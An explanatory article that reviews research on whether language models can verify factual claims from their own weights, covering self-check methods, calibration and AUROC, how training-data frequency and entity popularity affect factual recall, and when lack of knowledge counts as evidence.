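# Can a Language Model Check Claims About Things It Never Learned?

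## What it means to check a claim from memory

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models and answer factual questions fluently whether or not the answers are right. An obvious remedy is to ask the model afterwards whether what it wrote is true. Unless it can use a search engine, it has to check the claim against what it learned in training.

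Language models have the most trouble with people about whom little has been written. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses one of its own authors as an example: Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year for the degree: ChatGPT's answer was Carnegie Mellon University in 2002, DeepSeek's was Harvard in 2005, and Llama's was MIT in 2007.

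Suppose someone asks the model to mark each sentence in a short biography true or false, and the biography includes a sentence like that. The dissertation sentence has no single right mark, because it asserts a title, a university and a year. The chatbots named three different universities, so at most one of them got the university right, and its sentence would then be partly true. Such mixed sentences are common. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write biographies of 183 people. The average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The researchers therefore split the text into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each, and compared every claim with Wikipedia. About 80% of ChatGPT's claims were supported for the best-known people and 16% for the least known. That version of ChatGPT is long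 out of date, but the atomic claim is still the standard unit for this kind of checking.

### Where the facts are

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. During training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments in a real text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the one that actually came next more probable. Facts get into the weights because they help with this prediction, not because anyone enters them one by one. For example, the fact that a person was born in Shanghai helps to predict the word "Shanghai" in that person's biography.

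Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this in a small model that they trained on biographies of invented people. The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its performance then stalled for a while before it began to link particular birthplaces and employers to particular names. From then on, it also made confident predictions about people who had never appeared in its training text. But it was less confident about them than about the people who had, and checking a claim from memory requires some such difference.

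A language model trained on text with the names removed answers far fewer factual questions. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text answered 40.3% of the questions in LAMA, a standard set of factual questions, while its counterpart trained on anonymised text answered 3.8%.

Both of those figures are closed-book results, meaning the model answered from its weights alone, with no search and no documents. A closed-book model may still reason at length before it answers. Current models can recall a great deal this way. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) drew 1,094 questions from web pages that a standard quality filter would have thrown out, choosing facts on which sources disagree. The three best of 32 models recalled at least one of the documented answers, without adding a wrong one, on 97 to 98% of the questions.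 So what counts as obscure has shifted since 2023, though perhaps by less than this figure suggests, because the paper kept a question only if authoritative public sources backed each answer. One of its examples is Mother Teresa's birth date, which is easier to recall than a fact about a regional official mentioned only twice on the whole web.

A model can catch a mistake that its own weights produced, for two reasons. The first is that when a biography calls for a birth date, the model gives the likeliest candidate, even if it is barely likelier than the next. A check can reveal how weak that choice was. The second is that recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on basketball results from around 2013. When asked for the final score of a game, the model was right half the time. When shown a score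 and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones, an average of 84%. Guessing is far easier on a yes-or-no question, so the figures need adjusting before they can be compared. A judge who knew 68% of the games and guessed at random on the rest would also average 84%, and 68% is still clearly more than half.

### How a model checks itself

The simplest self-check shows the model its claim and asks whether it is true. The model can state a percentage in words, or a researcher can read off the probabilities it gives to the possible replies. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, do the second. They ask for "Yes" or "No" and compute

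confidence = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

If the model puts 0.60 on "Yes", 0.15 on "No" and the rest on other words, its confidence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. This takes almost no computation, since the model has to produce only one word. But the model may give a claim a higher confidence merely because someone has put it forward, a tendency known as suggestibility.

A checker can ask a fresh question without showing the model the claim. If the biography gives 1931 as the year of birth, the checker asks in a new conversation when the person was born and compares the answer with 1931. In chain-of-verification, a published procedure, the model writes these questions itself.

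Sampling means asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and checking how far the answers agree. The three different birthdays a model gave for Kalai would fail this test. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model that has learned a popular error will repeat it every time. Each sample also requires a separate run of the model.

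Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of its answers. This activity consists of long lists of numbers that the model computes while it processes a claim. Researchers collect these numbers for many claims already known to be true or false, then train a small classifier to tell the two apart. The same activity can contain a familiarity signal, which differs between names the model recognises and names it does not. These methods require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell their models as a service seldom give.

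*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early and much-cited paper from Anthropic, reported that such checks can work. The researchers had models answer questions in trivia, arithmetic and programming, then showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to "true" P(True). In the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. On short questions, its judgments improved further when it saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them.

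Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was mostly near 50% whatever the answer. Models of every size were also better at judging the answers of smaller models than those of larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues suspected that a model's own answers lie close to the point where its judgement switches between true and false. The result is dated because these models are many generations old, and most of them had not gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

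### Ranking well and being overconfident

Two measures tell how good a check is, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose that a model has written ten atomic claims about an invented bridge engineer, and that its self-check gives them these scores:

| Claim | In fact | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was an engineer | true | 0.99 |
| Was German | true | 0.98 |
| Designed bridges | true | 0.97 |
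| Studied in Berlin | false | 0.96 |
| Worked in Hamburg | true | 0.95 |
| Was born in 1902 | false | 0.94 |
| Had two brothers | false | 0.92 |
| Wrote a book on steel arches | true | 0.90 |
| Retired in 1968 | false | 0.88 |
| Died in Kiel | false | 0.86 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Five true and five false claims make 25 true-false pairs. If the true claim scores higher in 21 of them, the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

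Calibration measures how closely confidence matches the share of claims that are true. About 80% of the claims given 80% confidence should be true, for example. Here the average confidence is 93.5%, but only half the claims are true. Someone who trusted every claim scored 0.90 or higher would accept eight, three of them false. Subtracting 0.435 from every score would lower the average confidence to 50%, the share of claims that are true, but would not change the AUROC, because the claims would stay in the same order. A check that gave all ten claims 50% would be calibrated but would not help distinguish true claims from false ones.

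Ten claims are too few to measure calibration properly. Researchers use thousands, sort them by confidence into groups (usually ten), and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average is called the expected calibration error.

Real models show the pattern in the table. Xie and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. Its self-check reached an AUROC of 0.829 with a calibration error of 0.255, so its confidence and accuracy differed by about 25 percentage points on average. It gave roughly 69% of its answers a confidence of 0.9 or more, but only 54% of all its answers were correct. Even if every correct answer was in that high-confidence group, more than a fifth of the group was wrong.

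Xie and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good answers and so pushes probabilities towards zero or one. When they trained the model further on examples that included self-checks, the calibration error fell to 0.050 and the AUROC rose to 0.908. Further training can therefore partly correct the overconfidence, at least on the kinds of question it covers.

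AUROC also lets us compare the forms of check. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 methods on nine collections of atomic claims written by people or models, or generated from templates. With Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the probability of the claim's wording had an average AUROC of 0.709. Asking the model for a score in words gave 0.747, and a classifier trained on its internal activity gave 0.777. The much larger GPT-4.1 reached 0.84 from memory.

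Llama also achieved an average of 0.777 when it read search results before giving its score in words, so the classifier did as well on average without looking anything up. That average calls for caution because it includes template-made claims about cities and companies. Vazhentsev and colleagues note that earlier work had used these claims so often that they no longer reveal differences between methods.

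All these numbers depend on an answer key, which is incomplete for obscure subjects. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory and compared claims from them with outside sources. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and was inconclusive for the remaining 30.5%. Some of those inconclusive claims are surely true and some invented, and nobody can grade a model's self-check on them without more research.

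### Judging a claim and judging one's own knowledge

A self-check can test either whether a claim is true or whether the model has learned enough to judge it. A model may do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

A single confidence score doesn't show whether a model has learned the relevant fact or is only estimating how likely the claim is. Take the claim that a certain village schoolteacher was born on 4 May. A model that has learned nothing about the teacher, and has no reason to favour any date, should put the claim at about 1 in 365. A model that has learned that the birthday is 9 October should also put it near zero. Both scores mean "almost certainly false", but only the second is based on a learned fact about the teacher. A high score can also come from an estimate. A model can rate "was born in Poland" at 90% because of a Polish surname, and be right nine times in ten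 about people it has learned nothing about.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues distinguished P(True), which is about the world, from a second score, P(IK), for "I know", which is about the model. The model gives P(IK) before anyone has proposed an answer. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and trained it to predict the share of correct answers. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the model was given a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

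On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.864. When the task was to supply the missing last word of a passage, the AUROC was only 0.606. P(IK) may also partly reflect which questions are hard for everyone, rather than what the particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them could answer. The model that could answer gave the higher P(IK), but by only about six percentage points. Most of the signal may therefore have come from general difficulty, and a little from self-knowledge.

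P(IK) is also about answering, which is harder than judging. GPT 5.4 could judge basketball scores that it could not have supplied, so a model that correctly predicts it could not answer a question may still be able to judge a proposed answer. The mismatch in the other direction is more worrying. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model of its family, declined most requests for little-documented facts, which was sensible because it almost never got them right. When asked whether a candidate answer was correct, however, it gave a verdict instead of declining.

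## When a model has learned a fact, and when it has not

How far we can trust a model's verdict on a claim depends largely on what the model learned about the fact during training. It may recall the fact reliably, however the question is worded. It may have stored the fact but recall it only sometimes. It may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned something false instead.

Researchers tell these conditions apart by asking the model the same thing many times. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model without the later training that produces an assistant. They put four sample questions with answers in front of each real question, to show the model the format, and repeated this with ten different sets of samples. For each set they recorded one answer in which the model always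 took the likeliest next word, and 16 in which it chose its words with some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question, and the answers decide the category:

| Category | Rule | Question | Right answer | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten likeliest-word answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some of those ten are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
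| WeaklyKnown | None of the ten is right, but at least one of the 160 random answers is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | Film director, actor, musician, journalist |
| Unknown | None of the 170 is right | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

The model recalls HighlyKnown facts reliably, but MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts only sometimes. Of all the questions, 24% were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. The shares vary with the model and the questions. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which uses the same categories, 46.6% of the facts were HighlyKnown and 15.8% Unknown.

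A fact that the model has learned wrongly has no category of its own. Suppose a newspaper misprints a mayor's year of birth and twenty websites copy it. A model trained on those pages might give the wrong year all 170 times, and the procedure would classify the fact as Unknown because it counts only right answers. The wrong answers can help distinguish a learned error from a guess. For Benedict, the model named four different states, which looks like guessing. A learned error is also the hardest case for a self-check, since the model may be as confident in the misprint as in any true date.

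Sometimes the model answers a question with a fact it learned about a different subject. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The right answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, a better-known author who wrote another novel with that title.

A model can also learn one account of a disputed fact and miss another. On the disputed facts that Pan and colleagues collected, even the most complete model, Kimi-K3, gave all the documented answers only 52% of the time, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5%. A model that has learned only one of two accounts may well mark the other as false.

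### Lucky guesses and unlucky prompts

The categories can overstate what a model has learned. A model that has learned nothing about Scott McGrew will still sometimes answer "journalist", because journalism is a common occupation. If each random answer has a 2% chance of being "journalist", and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of 160 is right is 1 − 0.98^160, or 96%. The other answers in the table (film director, actor, musician) look like guesses at common occupations, so the model may never have learned this WeaklyKnown fact.

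Harder questions reduce the problem. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) concentrates on facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as exact founding years. A model can easily narrow a founding year to the period from 1500 to 2025, but that leaves about 500 candidates. If it picked one of 500 years at random for each of 160 questions, it would still have a 27% chance of getting at least one right. A single right answer among 160 is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned any of these facts, but a dozen would be strong evidence.

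Prompts can also make a model look more ignorant than it is. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a small model, Llama 2 7B, correctly completed the sentence "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". When the prompt asked for Barrow's professional field instead, the model replied that this was unclear from the biographical information provided, although the prompt contained none. A researcher who used only that question would have concluded that the model had never learned the fact.

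This is why Gekhman and colleagues used ten prompts. They checked the result by training the model further on other questions and testing it again. It then answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown questions correctly, so most of those facts were probably missing. When they classified facts using fewer prompts, the model later got more of the supposedly unknown ones right. As a shortcut, they also tried showing the model the correct answer and calling the fact unknown if P(True) was low. This separated known from unknown facts less cleanly than the 170 answers did. The comparison was preliminary, and the study used only one model.

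### How often the training text has to contain a fact

Three studies from 2022 and 2023 showed that models learn a fact more reliably the more often it appears in their training text. The models they studied are long obsolete, so the percentages they reported are of historical interest.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

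Human annotators, who could read the relevant text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every document relevant to a sample of the questions (about 30% of the text), and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had had few.

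Companies seldom publish their training text, so Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article as a substitute. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of structured facts. The questions cover 16 kinds of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A far smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, answered about 15% of those 4,000 correctly. The researchers concluded that making models larger helped mainly with popular facts.

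*Head-to-Tail*, the source of the *Choke* question, contains 18,000 questions about films, books, academic work and general subjects. Sun and colleagues ranked the entities by popularity, measured by views and votes where available and otherwise by the number of recorded facts or works. They then divided each ranking into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. The groups therefore differ greatly in size, with more than 99.9% of all films in the tail. GPT-4, which was allowed to answer "unsure", got 40.3% of the head questions right, 33.4% of the torso questions and 19.0% of the tail questions. For films alone, the figures were 59%, 55% and 11%.

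The sharp drop for films fits a later explanation. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, start from the fact that a model has limited room in its weights. Training fills that room with whatever most reduces errors in predicting text. Storing a fact prevents errors only when the fact comes up, while general patterns of language help nearly everywhere. A fact is therefore worth storing only if it comes up often enough, and the theory gives a formula for how often:

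threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here M is the model's size, and α describes how quickly prediction errors on ordinary web text fall as models grow. A larger model has already learned more general patterns, so it gains more by storing a rare fact.

One test of this used web text mixed with biographies of invented people. In one run, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still memorised almost none of them, because each made up too small a share of the whole. A raw count of mentions can therefore mislead, because learning depends on how much of the training text a fact takes up. In another experiment, the measured exponent α + 1 was 1.152, close to the theory's prediction of 1.283. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

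Gu and colleagues then used PopQA to find the number of page views above which a model answers 60% of the questions correctly. This threshold generally fell as models grew in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, though at different rates. So the 2022 results on PopQA's rarest questions may have been flat because the models of the time were too small to reach the threshold, rather than because size doesn't help on such questions.

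### How far newer models have moved it

Newer models do far better on obscure questions. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested models on facts that very rarely appear on the web, such as how many goals the footballer Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 81.4% correctly, and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro answered 89.7% correctly in a single run. The question set appears to contain only a few dozen items, so a difference of a few points means little.

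A much larger test also separates facts that are missing from facts that a model fails to recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that text, two in each direction. For example, they asked where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model passed only if more than half of its gradable answers to each of the four questions were correct.

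GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Yet the strongest models failed to recall 26 to 34% of them when answering at once, and still failed on 11 to 12% after reasoning first. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show where popularity matters:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
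| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

For facts like these, models now usually fail because they can't recall what they have stored, whereas older studies assumed they had never stored it. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall immediately. For facts they had not stored, the share was at most 20%. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning helps models reach answers to simple factual questions that are practically unreachable without it. However, a model that invents facts while reasoning is more likely to end with a wrong answer.

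Calderon and colleagues found no systematic difference between questions worded like the Wikipedia article and questions worded more naturally. Wording can still affect individual questions, since a model may do equally well with both styles overall but answer a particular question about Isaac Barrow in only one of them.

Their test for storage is generous because the article text, which averages 116 words, may help a model recall a fact when a bare claim would not. The facts are also less obscure than they might seem, because even a rarely viewed Wikipedia page is about something that somebody thought was worth an article.

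Saeed and Razniewski examined 433 of the encyclopedia articles that gpt-5-mini wrote from memory, all on subjects that Wikipedia lacks, and found usable evidence on the web for 311. That evidence supported 57.6% of the claims, contradicted 0.6% and left 41.8% undecided. The low share of contradicted claims is impressive, but the model chose what to write about each subject, whereas a checker must handle any claim it is given.

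When models write longer texts, they are still much less accurate about obscure subjects than famous ones. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's texts about well-known entities had factuality scores of 0.74 to 0.88, depending on the subject area, while its texts about little-known entities scored 0.50 to 0.63. A model may therefore answer most short questions about obscure things correctly but still get many details wrong when it describes one.

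### What popularity measures miss

Most of these studies use popularity as a proxy for how often the training text states a fact. Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) note in *TailNLG* that "long-tail entity" has no generally accepted definition. They combine the number of Wikidata statements with the number of Wikipedia pages, while other researchers use page views or links.

Page views are a fair substitute for how familiar a name is to a model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the probability that 22 models assigned to the names. The correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, page views can rise after a model's training text is complete. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) gives Greenland as an example, and stops counting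 views at the end of 2024 to match the training data of the model it studies.

A more serious fault is that popularity is measured for a person or place as a whole, and a model can learn some facts about them without learning others. Thousands of pages may give a film star's date of birth, while only one names the star's primary school. Even when Sun and colleagues kept only the most popular tenth of their head questions, GPT-4 answered just 46% correctly.

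*Beyond Questions* (2026) found something similar with GPT-5.4 and 600 entities, which it ranked by their number of Wikidata statements. The model recalled 47% of the available facts about the most popular group and 34% for the two less popular ones. But its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, was lowest for the most popular group, at 62%, and highest for the least popular, at 69%. Perhaps the model goes into more detail when the subject is familiar. The details in a famous person's biography are not necessarily more reliable than those in a less famous person's.

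The number of documents that mention the subject and the answer together is a better estimate of how often the fact appears than the number that mention either one alone. When Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions with fewer than five documents mentioning both, the counts for the subject alone and the answer alone no longer predicted accuracy.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, compared the measures. They asked three models about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured the fame of each subject and each answer by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both. In six of the nine combinations of model and topic, the number of articles mentioning both predicted correct answers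 best. For Llama 3 8B on songs, this number had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy, compared with 0.28 for the song's fame and 0.16 for the performer's.

Basketball was the main exception. For Llama 3 and Qwen2, both small models, the fame of the birthplace predicted accuracy best, but this correlation reflected lucky guesses more than knowledge. The models often did not recognise the player and named a popular city instead, which was correct when the player happened to come from there.

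A document can also contain two names without stating the fact that connects them. When Kandpal and colleagues read one document containing both names for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents had enough information to answer. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 where the computer scientist Josef Kittler received his doctorate. It answered the University of Surrey, where he was a professor for many years, but the doctorate is from Cambridge. This kind of mistake may not be typical, because Ni and colleagues found that models' wrong answers tend to be more famous than the right ones but appear with the subject less often.

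### Facts a model holds but does not produce

Some facts are so hard to recall that a model practically never states them, although it can pick them out when it sees them. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collected right and wrong answers to the same question and compared them in pairs:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

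This resembles AUROC, except that it only compares answers to the same question, so a model cannot do well just by telling easy questions from hard ones. An answer's score can be the probability that the model produces it, the model's P(True) for it, or the output of a classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

One question in the study was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo Buses" practically none. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight comparisons. The probability of producing each answer ranked the right one higher in three of the eight, P(True) did so in five, and the classifier in all eight. The weights evidently held enough information to identify the manufacturer, even though the model kept answering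 BMW.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. P(True) always ranked the answers better than the probability of producing them did. The classifier's average K was about 40% higher than that of the best other score. The advantage ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

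On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list of sampled answers. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

These are small models, but larger ones also recognise facts they fail to recall. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74% when the question reversed it. Reversing the question made it no harder when the models could choose from several answers.

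A check can therefore confirm a fact that the model would never have written, if someone supplies the right answer. When the model must supply the candidate answers itself, the gain is small. The three small models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average when they always took the most likely next word. Letting the classifier choose among a model's own 1,000 answers raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers made sure the list included the correct answer, the classifier chose correctly 32.0% of the time.

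## Whether a claim can be judged without the knowledge it needs

A classifier could pick out the maker of the Volvo B58 because the model's weights held enough information to favour Volvo Buses over BMW. When the weights hold nothing about a fact, a simple argument suggests that no check from memory can work:

1. To tell whether a claim is true, a checker needs information about the fact.
2. In a closed-book check, the model's weights are the only source of information.
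3. The weights hold no information about this fact.
4. So the verdict can reflect only how plausible such claims are in general.

The argument is about what information a model has, so it also applies to more intelligent models. But a model can sometimes reach the right verdict by judging whether a claim is generally plausible.

### Twenty possible birth years

Suppose a model writes that a church organist was born in 1931. Its training text never mentioned her. The model can infer from the rest of the biography that she was born between 1921 and 1940, but it has no evidence favoring any of those 20 years. It should therefore give each year a probability of 5%.

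Now someone asks the model to check all 20 claims, from "born in 1921" to "born in 1940". Only one is true, and the model gives it the same 5% probability as the 19 false ones. A tie counts as half a win in AUROC, so the model scores 0.5, no better than guessing.

Yet if the model marks all 20 claims false, it is right about 19 of them. The 5% probability it gives each claim is also perfectly calibrated, since exactly 5% of the claims are true, but the model can't tell which one is true. A test that paired the true year with a single false one would expose this, because marking everything false would then be right only half the time.

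Thinking for longer doesn't help either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) points out that reasoning only processes what a fixed model already contains, so it can't add information about the answer. Any guess about the organist has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, however long the model thinks.

They also tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without search, and told most of them to answer only when sure. For most models, more reasoning brought little or no gain in accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini produced over eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost the same accuracy. More reasoning often changed whether a model answered at all. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share that the small open model gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage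 points with more reasoning, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors when it reasoned more, but in 93% of the cases where an error disappeared, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when a researcher received an honour from AAAI, an association of AI researchers. It declined to answer after a little reasoning, but with more reasoning it wrongly suggested "maybe in 2005" and then became fairly sure of that year as it invented supporting details.

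Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored, as Calderon and colleagues found, but it can't add a new one to the weights. Zhao and colleagues also note that turning on reasoning can improve results, and that the benefit levels off as the model reasons for longer.

### What patterns and other people's claims add

The organist example is extreme because it makes all 20 years equally likely. In practice, the weights nearly always contain some relevant information, such as which first names were common in which decade. Suppose the organist's first name makes each of the ten later years 8% likely and each of the ten earlier years 2% likely.

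If the true year is one of the later ten, which happens 80% of the time, it outranks ten false years and ties with nine. That is worth 14.5 wins out of 19. If it is one of the earlier ten, it only ties with nine and gets 4.5 out of 19. The AUROC is therefore

0.8 × 14.5/19 + 0.2 × 4.5/19 = 0.66.

A model can score an AUROC well above 0.5 on people it has learned nothing about. Its best guess would still be right only 8% of the time, and it couldn't rank the ten later years against each other. An AUROC of 0.66 on obscure people is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about them, since the score may reflect what it has learned about first names.

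A model can judge some claims using general rules alone. Perhaps nobody has ever written down that 17 is less than 252,395, but a model that has learned how numbers work can confirm it. The sceptical argument applies to arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern would reveal. When patterns narrow down a fact without fully determining it, the argument applies only to the part they leave open.

The claim itself can also carry information, so the weights are not always the only source. People who state a birth year usually have some reason for it. If a writer gets 90% of such dates right, a checker should give that writer's "born in 1931" a probability of 90%, even if it knows nothing about the organist. This reasoning fails when a model checks its own claim, because the date came from the same weights the model now uses to check it and adds no new information. If suggestibility raises the model's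 confidence anyway, the model is treating its own guess as evidence from someone else.

Whether a model has stored anything about a fact depends on the model and the fact. The strongest models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so the argument has little force for those models on similar material. It matters more for claims about private individuals, parish records and local news.

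### When never having heard of something is evidence

People often reject a claim because they have never heard of it. In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (1975), Collins, Warnock and colleagues proposed that people draw a "lack-of-knowledge inference": I would remember this if it were true, I don't remember it, so it is false.

In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) describe asking a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he hadn't, because nobody would forget that. Not remembering a meeting with an undersecretary in the diplomatic corps would be much weaker evidence that it never happened, except for an expert in foreign affairs, who could expect to remember even minor diplomats.

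An experiment with 14 students tested both factors, importance and expertise. The students rated how likely various events were on a scale from −5 to +5. One question asked how likely it is that someone who has seen an oriole and a starling has also seen a robin. In another version, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and the students rated how likely it was that she had seen a robin and forgotten. Across ten such scenarios, the average rating fell from 1.26 to −0.78 when the students learned that the person had no memory of the event.

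The average rating fell from 2.39 to −0.97 for memorable things, such as a robin, but only from 0.12 to −0.59 for less memorable ones, such as a wren. It also depended on the person's expertise, averaging −1.46 when an expert didn't remember the event and −0.10, close to neutral, when a novice didn't.

A short calculation shows why these factors matter. Let p be the probability of the claim before anyone searches their memory, and let r be the chance that they would remember it if it were true. Assuming that nobody remembers things that are false,

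P(true, given no memory of it) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p).

Suppose 20% of people marry twice. If a film star had married twice, a model trained on thousands of articles about the star would very probably have learned of it, so r, the probability that it would have, might be 0.95. If the model finds no trace of a second marriage, the probability that there was one drops from 20% to about 1%. For a church organist about whom the model has read little, r might be 0.01, and the probability drops only to 19.8%. Finding no trace of a second marriage is therefore useful evidence only in the film star's case.

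The value of r depends on the claim as well as the person. Suppose someone claims that the organist was once prime minister of her country. A model that doesn't recognise her name can confidently reject this, because if it were true, the training text would mention her often. The inference works for obscure people when the claim, if true, would have made them famous. It doesn't help with a claim about the organist's year of birth, because the model would be unlikely to have learned the year even if it were correct. It also fails for events that happened after the training text ends, however important they are.

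To use the inference, a model has to estimate r, which means judging how complete its own knowledge of a topic is. Gentner and Collins suspected that people do this by noticing how many similar things they can recall. In a second experiment, also with 14 students, the person in the scenario remembered either two or five similar things. The missing memory lowered the ratings by 1.32 points when the person remembered two things and by 0.63 when the person remembered five. This is the opposite of what their suspicion predicts, since remembering five should have suggested greater expertise and made the missing memory stronger evidence against the claim.

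The students may have focused on the list of remembered things and overlooked what it implied about the person's knowledge. The experiments were also small, and the questions were about other people's memories, not the students' own. The results show that people think absence of memory is better evidence in some cases than in others, but not how people tell which case they are in. A language model faces the same difficulty. If it overestimates how much it has learned about a small town, it will reject true claims about the town just because they are unfamiliar.

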